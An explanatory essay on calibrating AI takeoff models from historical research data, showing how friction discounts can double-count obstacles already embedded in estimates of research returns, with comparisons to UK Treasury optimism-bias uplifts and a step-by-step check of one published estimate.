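# Counting frictions twice in AI takeoff models calibrated from historical data

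## How takeoff models take their parameters from history

AI takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Economists and forecasters have built mathematical models of how fast a takeoff would go. Since nobody has yet observed a full takeoff, they calibrate these models on history, which means choosing parameter values that make the models reproduce the record of earlier research.

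The historical data used to calibrate takeoff models come from the work of human researchers, who ran some experiments that failed, duplicated some of each other's work and had to wait for training runs to finish. A friction is anything that makes progress slower than the model's inputs alone would allow. Suppose a modeller uses such data to estimate how much research it takes to double the efficiency of AI software, and finds a value of 1.4 on a scale where anything above 1 means accelerating progress. She reasons that real research is messier than an equation, so she cuts the figure by 30 per cent for "real-world friction". That leaves 0.98, which changes her forecast from accelerating progress to gradually slowing progress. If the friction she had in mind was already slowing research in the historical data, she has counted it twice.

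### The feedback loop

Developers can improve AI by using more computing hardware or by making software progress, which means better algorithms, data and training methods. Software is the quicker route to a takeoff. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved system to work on further research almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Forecasters therefore pay special attention to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI accelerates software progress while the stock of hardware stays fixed.

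AI systems do research that makes software more efficient, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which then do more research. This feedback loop is complete when AI research is fully automated, meaning that AI systems can do every task of human AI researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems.

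AI systems already write much of the code at the companies that build them, which creates a weaker version of the loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong this loop must become to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or hardware. They tentatively estimate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since coding agents appeared is about 9 per cent, and they think it has been rising.

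Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to show how the two effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. It takes two papers to double the software's efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

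What happens next depends on how many papers the second doubling takes. Suppose it takes 6, and the third takes 18. Two AI researchers need three months to write 6 papers, and four need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce keeps doubling but progress slows down, an outcome Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". Now suppose the second doubling takes only 3 papers. Two AI researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps rising by half each time, four of them finish the third doubling in a little over a month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but more slowly than the workforce grows. Taken literally, the sequence reaches infinite efficiency eight months after the start, so something outside the toy model, physical limits if nothing else, has to end it. In the borderline case, the doublings take 2, 4 and 8 papers, and each lasts two months.

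### The law of motion

Most takeoff models put this contest into an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Applied to software it reads:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, or how much useful AI work a given amount of computing yields, and dS/dt is the rate at which S rises. R is the research input at that moment, such as the number of researchers. The constant a sets the overall rate.

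The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because people working at the same time get in each other's way or do the same thing twice. Economists call this duplication effect "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate of software, a × R^λ × S^(−β), so when β is above zero, the same researchers achieve less percentage growth as the software gets better.

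Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of estimating this law, and they single out the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Its importance comes out when AI systems take over the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a plain-language summary of the same work, gives the step that closes the loop. With a fixed stock of hardware c, the research input is the hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it:

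R = c × S

Substituting that into the growth rate gives a × c^λ × S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1), the growth rate rises with S. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

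Cunningham and colleagues state the same condition in elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. Without the loop, and with a constant human workforce, software would have to become easier to improve as it advanced. That requires β below zero, which studies of past software progress do not find.

r is easier to interpret when λ is 1. Adding up both sides of the law over time then shows that S^β grows in proportion to all the research done so far, once the starting level is small by comparison. Hence r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, which is how Eth and Davidson define it. In their toy model, r is about 0.63 if each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it needs one and a half times as many. Neither value depends on how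 many papers the first doubling took.

### Estimating r from past research

Modellers estimate r from the available data, which describe work by people, and assume that the same relation between effort and improvement will hold at full automation, when machines do the work. They need two data series, one measuring software efficiency and one serving as a proxy for research input.

If both series grow at steady exponential rates, r can be estimated with a single division. For S to grow at a constant rate, R^λ × S^(−β) must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of S. This means that r, or λ/β, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. In computer vision, efficiency doubled about every 9 months from 2012 to 2022. Erdil and colleagues counted authors who published on computer vision with deep learning, and their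 simple ratio of 1.45 implies that this number doubled about every 13 months. The ratio is above 1 because efficiency grew faster than the number of authors.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input can mislead badly when growth is uneven. For example, the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, grew by about 55 per cent a year, while the number of tests that its developers ran grew by about 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the full law of motion to some 250 observations, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. They got an r of 0.83, which is about a third of the simple ratio and on the other side of the threshold.

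For the remaining fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started with a deliberately vague prior distribution and updated it on that one figure using Bayesian inference. These fields are computer vision; reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward; linear programming, a family of optimisation problems; and SAT solvers, programs that determine whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true.

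| Field and period | Growth of software efficiency | Proxy for research input | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | About 55% a year | Tests run on proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | Authors publishing in the field | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | Authors publishing in the field | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
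| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | Authors publishing in the field | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | Authors publishing in the field | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90 per cent intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The SAT solver estimate is also the least reliable of the five. Its two-year doubling time is based on a remark in an earlier paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that remark with the usual two-year doubling of hardware efficiency.

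Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has by far the best data. Eth and Davidson rely instead on the estimate for computer vision, which has thin data but which they consider closer to the systems that might automate research. The estimate of r is below 1 for chess and above 1 for vision, but neither rules out a value on the other side of 1.

The outputs do not quite match the theory either. In the derivation above, S must be running efficiency, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of hardware can support. The vision data measure the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs. Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 does not apply exactly in those two cases.

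The estimate of r depends heavily on which people one counts as research input. In a young field, a narrow count, such as people on the leading projects, often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base, and faster input growth means a lower r. A count of authors also omits the computing power they used for experiments.

Smooth data also make it hard to correct for one friction at a time. When efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, a statistician can recover the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately. The United States economy is an extreme case. Erdil and colleagues had 67 yearly figures for productivity and for the number of researchers, but the two series moved so closely together that for this purpose the data were worth about three independent observations. The estimate of r was still fairly stable, at 0.25 to 0.32 depending on the method, but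 it assumed that researchers drive productivity at all, which the data barely supported. Chess was the only case in which the series diverged enough to estimate both exponents separately, at 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. At that λ, doubling the testing effort raised the speed of progress by about 31 per cent.

Newer estimates extend to language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with ranges that again include values both below and above 1. It cautions that the measures of both input and output are very imperfect. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at such levels after full automation and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about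 a year and a half, so that five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does at today's pace.

The modelling paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that both it and Eth and Davidson's report draw heavily on the 2024 estimates. Errors in those estimates therefore affect both works, and any agreement between their forecasts may be due to the shared source.

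### The base pace and r

A forecast also takes its base pace from history. This is the observed speed of software progress from which the forecast starts. Eth and Davidson put it at one doubling about every 6 months, the midpoint of two other figures. The first is for training efficiency in language models, which doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. It omits gains from improvements made after training. The second is for the cost of running a model of given ability, which halved about every 4 months. It includes some savings from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Cunningham and colleagues use a single narrow measure, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2, and report a 700-fold gain from 2019 to 2026, or one doubling about every 9 months.

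The base pace, together with the sudden growth of the research workforce at full automation, determines how long the first doubling takes, and r determines whether later doublings get longer or shorter. Eth and Davidson suggest a month or two as a ballpark figure for the first doubling. In their illustration, it takes one month and λ is 1. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still adds up to a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

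The effect of a discount for friction therefore depends heavily on where the modeller applies it. If she halves the base pace, every date in the forecast ends up twice as far from the starting point, but the model still predicts an explosion. If she cuts r from 1.4 to 0.98, as in the example at the beginning, she changes the shape of the curve. Under the same assumptions, doublings that took 30, 25 and 20 days now all take about a month, each very slightly longer than the last.

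### The frictions behind the data

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back automated research, and past researchers faced three of them:

- Returns to research diminished. Good ideas became scarcer, and additional researchers duplicated each other's efforts or struggled to divide the most valuable work into parallel parts.
- Researchers had limited computing power for testing ideas, which the literature calls experiment compute, and limited data for training.
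- Some steps simply took time. A training run for a leading model can last three months or more.

Everyday waste is another friction. Eth and Davidson expect that AI researchers could remove bugs and design flaws before an experiment starts, stop a run as soon as it has produced the important result, and set better priorities. These would be improvements only if human researchers have been losing time in these ways.

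Such losses affect the data even though no one records them as losses. An author who spends a year on an idea that fails adds one person to the input series and nothing to the output series. Two teams that make the same discovery count twice as input and once as output. Waiting months for a training run lengthens the observed doubling time, which slows the base pace. The effect on r is less direct because r compares growth rates. If the same share of projects fails every year, the failures reduce the constant a but don't change r. A friction lowers r when it gets worse as the field expands or as the software improves.

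The fourth friction on Chan and colleagues' list is that some research tasks may prove hard to automate and delay all the others. The historical data series barely reflect this friction, because people did whatever the machines could not.

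## When a friction discount counts the same friction twice

A modeller should discount a forecast only for the part of a friction that her data leave out. Suppose a friction removed a share d1 of the progress that researchers would otherwise have made in the years behind the data, and will remove a share d2 in the forecast period. The pace she observes is the frictionless pace multiplied by (1 − d1), and the pace she wants is the frictionless pace multiplied by (1 − d2). To get from one to the other, she multiplies the observed pace by

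(1 − d2) / (1 − d1)

The usual mistake is to multiply by (1 − d2) alone, which treats the observed pace as if it were the frictionless one.

Suppose the observed pace is 0.7, on a scale where the frictionless pace is 1, so d1 is 30 per cent. If the friction stays the same, the correct forecast is 0.7. A modeller who takes off another 30 per cent gets 0.49, a total discount of 51 per cent instead of the 30 per cent she intended. If she has reason to think the friction will rise to 40 per cent, the forecast should be 0.6, whereas taking 40 per cent off the observed pace would give 0.42. If the friction falls to 20 per cent, the pace rises to 0.8, so the correction is upward even though friction still slows research.

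If the friction rises from 30 to 40 per cent, Eth and Davidson's doubling time lengthens from 6 months to 7. Counting the original 30 per cent twice would wrongly lengthen it to 10.

If several frictions act independently, their correction factors multiply, and each friction that is as strong as it was in the historical data contributes a factor of 1. A modeller working through a list of plausible obstacles can easily forget this and apply a discount for each one. Five discounts of 10 per cent each lower the forecast by 41 per cent, but if all five frictions are real and unchanged, the right discount is zero.

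### Frictions in the base pace and frictions in r

The law of motion shows which parameter a friction affects. Let the friction remove a share d of progress at every moment:

dS/dt = (1 − d) × a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

If d is constant, then (1 − d) × a is also constant, so someone fitting the law to data could not tell a wasteful field with a high a from an efficient field with a low one. The exponents λ and β, and therefore r, are the same in both fields, so the friction affects only the base pace.

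*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* sets its model's constants jointly from the growth rates at the start of the simulation, instead of estimating each one separately. It takes software's recent doubling time to be 3 months and divides that by the speed-up expected from full automation. If 3 months is right, that figure already includes any steady waste in recent research.

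Cutting r for a constant friction is therefore a different error from cutting the base pace twice, because it can turn acceleration into slowdown. In the same model, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how strongly progress responds to extra researchers working in parallel. The modellers' median for p is 0.3. At their median r of 1.2, each early doubling is about 3 per cent shorter than the last. Cutting r by 30 per cent, to 0.84, makes each one about 4 per cent longer than the last. Taking the 30 per cent off the pace instead would make every doubling 43 per cent longer than it would otherwise have been, but successive doublings would still get shorter. If the friction was constant and already in her data, the modeller who cut r from 1.4 to 0.98 for "real-world friction" both counted it twice and applied it to the wrong parameter.

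Some frictions waste research input rather than reducing progress directly. If a share w of the input is wasted, the effective input is (1 − w) × R, and progress falls by a factor of (1 − w)^λ. This factor is also constant and doesn't change r, but the loss of progress is smaller than w whenever λ is below 1. At the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess engines, wasting 30 per cent of the input slows progress by only 13 per cent. So if a third of all experiments fail, a modeller can't simply set d1 to a third.

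A friction that strengthens as software improves does lower r, and the law of motion gives the size of the drop. If better systems take longer to evaluate, so that each doubling of software efficiency cuts the share of progress that survives this friction by a tenth, that share is proportional to S^(−0.15), and the 0.15 adds to β. With λ at 1, an r of 1.4 would fall to about 1.15. A friction that grows with the number of researchers, such as the effort of coordinating them, lowers λ, which also reduces r.

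Even then, cutting r may count the friction twice. If evaluation was already getting slower during the period the data covers, the estimate of β includes the extra 0.15 and the measured r is already 1.15. A further cut requires an argument that the friction will worsen faster with each doubling than it used to. If a friction grew throughout the historical period but will now level off, the measured r is too low for the forecast.

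### Four possible outcomes

The formula's result depends on what d1 was and what happens to it. A friction may be present in the historical data and either stay the same or change. It may be absent from the data and appear later. Finally, past research may have had an advantage, or negative friction, that later ends.

| What happens | d1 | d2 | Correction factor | An observed pace of 0.7 becomes |
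|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded and unchanged | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Embedded but changing: it grows | 30% | 40% | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| Embedded but changing: it shrinks | 30% | 20% | 1.14 | 0.8 |
| Absent from the data | 0 | 30% | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| A past advantage that ends | −25% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

The figure of 0.49 is correct in the fourth row, although the same arithmetic double-counted the friction in the earlier example. The two cases differ in the history of the friction, which a modeler can't learn from the model, however carefully they examine it.

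Failed experiments are already embedded in the historical data, so they need no discount, however common they are, if AI researchers' ideas fail about as often as people's. Bugs are also embedded, but their effect may well change, since Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to catch more of them. That would justify an upward correction. Training delays could justify a downward correction if training runs stay as long as they are while everything around them speeds up.

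A friction can be absent from the data. *How quick and big*, for example, assumes that nobody will pause the work to understand it, make it safe or assess the legal risk. If a company would in fact stop for one week in four to do these things, and companies almost never did so in the years behind the data, then the full 25 per cent discount is correct. Adjustment costs, which firms bear when they expand unusually fast, may also be largely missing from the data.

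Advantages that end are easier to overlook because they don't look like frictions. AI researchers have had more hardware for experiments almost every year. If that growth made progress 25 per cent faster than a fixed stock would have allowed, a forecast that holds the stock fixed has to divide the historical rate of progress by 1.25. A modeller who rejects every discount because the data already reflect the difficulties of research would get this case wrong, since the data also reflect the help researchers had.

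### Why d1 is rarely known

Measuring d1 would require comparing actual research with the same research minus the friction, which nobody has done for a whole field. In the available series, a year lost to a bad idea looks the same as a year in which good ideas were hard to find.

The alternative is to ask researchers, but their answers depend a good deal on the question. *How quick and big* draws on a survey of five researchers about how much faster AI progress would go with very abundant AI labour. Asked outright, they gave answers between 2 and 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When the interviewers asked them about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean rose almost threefold, to 14. Estimating d1 requires the same kind of guess about what the pace would be if certain obstacles went away, though these answers are not themselves estimates of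 d1.

That sort of uncertainty can leave the direction of a correction unclear. Suppose a modeller is confident that a friction will remove 40 per cent of progress in the forecast period but knows only that d1 is between 10 and 50 per cent. The correction factor is then between 0.67 and 1.2, so she doesn't know whether to lower or raise the forecast.

If she has grounds to think the friction will stay the same, the factor is 1 whatever d1 was, and she needs no estimate. If she expects it to change, its original level matters. Halving a friction that slowed progress by 10 per cent raises the pace by about 6 per cent, while halving one that slowed progress by 50 per cent raises it by 50 per cent.

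### The UK Treasury's rule for optimism bias

People who plan roads and hospitals have the same problem, and Britain has a written rule for it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* is the guidance that government departments must follow when appraising proposals that use public money. It covers optimism bias, the demonstrated tendency of planners to underestimate costs and delays and to overestimate benefits. Planners must first raise their estimates of cost and duration by percentages that reflect the average forecast error on similar past proposals. Later, as they identify specific risks and pay to prevent them, they must reduce those percentages in proportion to the risk prevented.

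A department with no record of its own errors may use generic figures from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, a supplement to the main guidance. These figures come from a 2002 study in which the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald examined 50 large public projects from the previous two decades.

| Type of project | Uplift to capital cost, upper and lower | Uplift to duration of works, upper and lower |
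|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% and 2% | 4% and 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% and 4% | 39% and 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% and 3% | 20% and 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% and 6% | 25% and 3% |
| Equipment and development | 200% and 10% | 54% and 10% |

Outsourcing contracts have a separate uplift of up to 41 per cent on operating costs. The upper figures are average overruns, not worst cases. Mott MacDonald found them by comparing final costs with the estimates in the outline business case, a fairly early stage of planning. Planners start from the upper figure and aim to reach the lower one by the time they award the contract.

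HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), which still uses these percentages, works through an imaginary non-standard civil engineering project, Option Spruce, with an estimated cost of £100 million. The planners add 66 per cent, or £66 million, for a total of £166 million. They then find a risk that would add £30 million to the cost and a £10 million measure that prevents it entirely. Paying for the measure raises the estimate to £110 million, and the uplift falls by £30 million to £36 million, for a total of £146 million. If the planners had left the uplift at £66 million, the total would have been £176 million and would still have included £30 million for a risk they had already paid to remove.

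Planners may also reduce the uplift for partial progress. In the supplement's example of a £100 million specialist hospital, the uplift starts at 51 per cent. The planners fully address four known causes of overruns, including weak contractors and poor project information, and 40 per cent of a fifth, an inadequate business case. Together these account for about 24 per cent of the typical overrun, so the uplift drops to 39 per cent. The Treasury wants tangible evidence for any such reduction and recommends independent verification.

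Under the current rule, the uplift falls when planners prevent a risk, but not when they only identify and price it. The Treasury defines contingency, the reserve for whatever may still go wrong, as the remaining uplift plus the value of any risk the planners have not prevented. Suppose Spruce's planners had found the £30 million risk and left it in place. Read literally, the definition would set contingency at the whole £66 million uplift plus the value of the risk, or as much as £96 million if the risk were certain to materialise. But the overruns behind the 66 per cent presumably include many caused by risks like this one, so by the test above, at least part of the £30 million would count twice. The Treasury's example doesn't show how to handle this case because it includes no unprevented risk.

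Transport planners have a stricter rule. The 2024 edition of the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, since replaced, calls a costed list of risks and a percentage uplift "alternative approaches" to reporting a scheme's total cost. Planners should still do both, because each helps them manage the project. The Institute of Risk Management's *Managing Cost Risk & Uncertainty In Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends considering cost and risk estimates side by side, partly "to combat double-counting".

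The analogy with takeoff models needs care because an engineer's £100 million estimate is a plan. It leaves out the overruns that similar projects suffered, so d1 is close to zero and one full uplift is correct. The base pace of software progress is an outturn, the planners' word for what actually happened, so it already includes delays and disappointments. The nearest equivalent in British planning is High Speed 2, a railway whose planners based their cost estimate on outturn costs and detailed risk registers. According to the Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*, this replaced the percentage uplifts. The railway's cost has since risen far above the early estimates, so avoiding a double count does not guarantee accuracy.

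Other parts of a takeoff model are closer to the engineer's plan. The speed-up at full automation is itself a forecast, and forecasters may be too optimistic about it, so a discount is reasonable in principle. But *How quick and big* already includes one. Four of its methods gave speed-ups in software progress of 10 to 28 times, and the modellers settled on a median of 8 because they wanted to be conservative and thought weaker AI systems might have taken some of the easy gains before full automation. A critic who lowers the 8 further should check that the modellers didn't already lower it for the same reason.

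### Projects unlike those in the sample

The Treasury's uplifts are a simple form of reference class forecasting, which predicts a plan's outcome from the actual outcomes of similar plans. The method grew out of work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people underestimate costs and completion times because they pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out. Its proponents call this approach the outside view, unlike the inside view that planners get by adding up the parts of their own project.

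The Department for Transport bases its uplifts on a larger and newer set of projects than the Treasury's. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects compiled the set. In the 2024 edition, planners add 46 per cent to the cost of a road scheme at the first business case, 23 per cent at the next and 20 per cent at the last. For IT projects, the figures are 69, 50 and 42 per cent. Both uplifts shrink as planners learn about their own scheme, but they are still substantial at the last business case.

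In *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, Oxford Global Projects describes the older practice of adding a fixed contingency, often 10 per cent, and reports the criticism that planners choose the amount arbitrarily. A round 30 per cent discount for "real-world friction" in a takeoff model has the same weakness. It isn't based on a reference class, so nobody can check which difficulties it covers or whether the historical data already includes them.

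Practitioners accept the objection that a historical uplift fits only projects like those in the sample. The Department for Transport advises planners whose scheme fits none of its categories to consider building their own reference class. Its rail figures come mainly from major new lines, so it has separate figures for small renewals. Homes England, the government's housing agency, commissioned research on overruns in its own kind of project for the same reason. *Cost estimating guidance*, a handbook for British government projects, warns that the chosen comparisons may not reflect conditions specific to the new project, and that the records may include only completed projects.

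The objection has more force for AI takeoff than for railways, because the model is calibrated on human research but forecasts automated research. A friction's presence in the data is therefore weak evidence that it will be the same size later. This is a reason to be unsure about d2, but it doesn't justify discounting for d1 a second time. A modeller who thinks some friction will slow automated research more than it slowed human research has to explain why, and can then include the increase in the formula.

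In construction, novelty counts to some extent as a reason in itself. The Department for Transport allows higher uplifts for particularly novel schemes, and it doesn't expect planners to go below its standard figures without evidence. It isn't clear that the same presumption holds for automated research. A new type of bridge can go wrong in most of the usual ways and some extra ones, whereas AI researchers might avoid some of the waste that has slowed human researchers.

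The warning about unfinished projects applies to d1 instead. Chess engines and computer vision have long records of measured progress partly because work on them succeeded. Fields that stalled are less likely to have left a usable data series. If so, the historical estimates include less friction than research in general has faced, and some discount would be justified in a forecast that depends on AI systems opening up lines of research that people have barely tried.

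## One published estimate checked step by step

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (August 2025), Davidson and Houlden reach a median r of 1.2 by making five adjustments to a historical estimate, and they give a reason for each. They start from 1.4, the figure Erdil and colleagues obtained for computer vision. The adjustments nearly triple r and then cut the larger figure by 70 per cent, so the net change is small, but a modest change to any of several steps would move the result below 1.

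| Step | r after the step | Reason | Kind of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from computer vision | 1.4 | The best data on a relevant field | None: past frictions stay embedded |
| Multiply by 2 | 2.8 | Efficient training also makes AI systems more capable | Change of unit |
| Multiply by 1.45 | 4 | The data omit improvements made after training | Missing output |
| Cut by a quarter | 3 | Experiment compute stops growing | A past advantage that ends |
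| Multiply by 9/16 | 1.7 | Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | A past advantage that ends |
| Subtract 0.5 | 1.2 | Returns get worse before full automation, assumed for 2030 | An embedded friction that grows |

Failed experiments and bugs already affected the vision data, and Davidson and Houlden make no further deduction for them in any of these steps, so the estimate avoids the simplest form of double counting. Two of the steps may still correct for the same thing.

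### The reasons behind the numbers

Davidson and Houlden need the factor of 2 because the vision data measure the computing power needed to train a system, while their model measures software by the research it can do. They count an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of an AI system. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better system on the same chips and also run that system on about 30 per cent less computing power. Small machine learning experiments suggest that the two effects together are worth about 1.7 doublings of the workforce, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and choose 2.

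The 1.45 covers improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompting and software that lets a model use tools. Davidson and Houlden think these improvements could matter a lot because they can make AI systems think faster, but suspect the gains run out quickly unless the underlying model improves too. They don't derive the 1.45 from data.

They reason that the first hardware cut is needed because growing computing power has let researchers run more experiments of any given size every year, and this increase will stop if hardware is fixed. They keep the cut to a quarter for two reasons. The most important experiments use nearly as much computing power as the largest training runs, which also grew, so researchers could never run many more of these experiments. Post-training work also depends less on large experiments.

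The 9/16 accounts for the effect of scale. Whenever hardware grew, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy gains. To estimate how much this helped, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's figure is 9 months.

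The last step assumes that software will come to resemble most other fields, where returns diminish faster. Davidson and Houlden put software about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away from its ultimate limits and let r fall in a straight line to zero over that distance, or by 0.17 per order of magnitude. They expect about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030. Their starting distance seems slightly wrong, because elsewhere the paper gives a median distance of 11 orders of magnitude from the point of full automation and 14 from the present. Spreading the fall over 14 orders of magnitude instead of 10 would leave r at about 1.3 by 2030.

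### Whether the two hardware cuts overlap

Both hardware cuts exist because AI companies kept buying more chips, and the extra chips had two benefits. If a company's hardware grows tenfold, its researchers can run ten times as many experiments of the old size or the same number at ten times the size. The quarter is for the lost growth in the number of experiments, and the 9/16 is for the lost growth in their size. A company can't use the same chips for both, so two full-sized cuts would count some of the hardware twice, and making the first cut small reduces that risk.

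OpenAI's 16-month figure also gives some support for keeping the cuts separate. It comes from a period when researchers were getting more computing power for experiments, which presumably helped them find the improvements that OpenAI measured. The figure therefore still includes the benefit of running more experiments, which only the other cut removes.

It is harder to defend the assumption that hardware scale explains the whole gap between 9 and 16 months. The studies differ in other ways:

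- OpenAI held performance fixed, not hardware. As software improved, the hardware needed to reach that performance shrank, and Davidson and Houlden note that progress at a truly fixed scale might be slightly faster.
- A fixed performance level shows how much cheaper an old result has become. A takeoff depends more on getting better results from the same hardware, and there may be more room for that. A reader made this point about a similar measurement in the online discussion of *How quick and big*, and Davidson agreed that it weakened one of his arguments about the limits of software.
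- The vision estimate is itself imprecise. Multiplying 1.4 by 9/16 gives 0.8, which is still at the edge of the 90 per cent interval that Erdil and colleagues reported, so at least some of the gap could be measurement error.

Both studies also measured only training efficiency, but the 9/16 factor reduces the allowance for post-training work as well. If that allowance were not reduced, the final r would be about 1.5 instead of 1.2.

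Scale does have some effect. Chan, Davidson, Eth and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high levels of training compute and relatively small ones at low levels. They treat the gains that growing hardware drove and the gains it only made possible as a single upward bias in r, and they don't estimate the size of that bias.

Davidson and Houlden apply the 9/16 correction only to r, but if it is right, it should probably affect the base pace too. A company that stops buying chips keeps the ones it has, so the lack of growth in experiment compute slows progress gradually, through r. But the easy gains at each new scale stop as soon as the scale stops growing. If software would have doubled every 16 months instead of every 9 without those gains, the model's recent doubling time of 3 months should become about 5.3 months. Correcting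 the pace as well as r would have the same effect as lowering their initial speed-up from 8 to 4.5.

### Whether the two upward factors overlap

The factor of 2 converts a gain in training efficiency into research output, and the factor of 1.45 adds gains missing from the training data. These are separate corrections as long as the evidence for the conversion doesn't already include post-training gains.

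The same two factors appear in the base pace. Davidson and Houlden shorten Epoch AI's estimates of 8 or 9 months for training efficiency to 6 months when they include post-training work, and to 3 when they include the value of greater capability. This isn't double counting, because r is a ratio of growth rates, and a new measure under which output grows twice as fast must also double r.

Research input is a bigger worry, because the 1.4 counts only authors in computer vision. If the output now includes post-training improvements, the input should include the people who made them. Leaving them out makes no difference if both groups grew at the same rate, but post-training is a younger field, and young fields often grow faster. If post-training did grow faster, 1.45 is too high.

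Davidson also had doubts about the size of the capability factor. In the discussion of *How quick and big*, he calculated that his assumptions make research 4 times as fast for each tenfold increase in effective training compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A calculation from other people's estimates gave only 2.2 times. He wrote that he might have given capability too much weight, although the lower figure implausibly implied that doubling effective training compute would help less than running twice as many copies.

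### How much each step matters

The table below changes one step at a time. The first row is Davidson and Houlden's own estimate, and the rest is new arithmetic. The chance that r exceeds 1 is based on their distribution, which extends from a third of the median to three times the median. The last column gives the time that 24 doublings of software would take, compared with six years at the recent pace. They count those doublings as three years of overall AI progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to hardware. The times in this column are based on a constant r and their medians for the other inputs, so the first doubling takes 11 days.

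| Change to the estimate | r | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Months for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% | 6 |
| No cut for experiment compute | 1.6 | 71% | 4 |
| No 9/16 for hardware scale | 2.1 | 84% | 3 |
| Labour share of 0.5 instead of the cut for experiment compute | 0.8 | 40% | 17 |
| Capability factor of 1.7, from the small experiments | 1.0 | 51% | 9 |
| Capability factor of 2.5, from human productivity | 1.5 | 68% | 5 |
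| No factor for post-training | 0.8 | 41% | 16 |
| No cut for worsening returns by 2030 | 1.7 | 74% | 4 |
| 9/16 applied to the base pace as well as r | 1.2 | 58% | 11 |

These results treat the 2030 step as a 30 per cent reduction, because Davidson and Houlden calculated the 0.5 as three tenths of 1.7.

If the two hardware cuts describe exactly the same effect, a modeller should keep only the larger one, the 9/16. r then rises to 1.6, which is the most that correcting for double counting between the two cuts could raise it. The value of 2.1 applies if the gap between the OpenAI and Epoch AI figures is unrelated to hardware scale.

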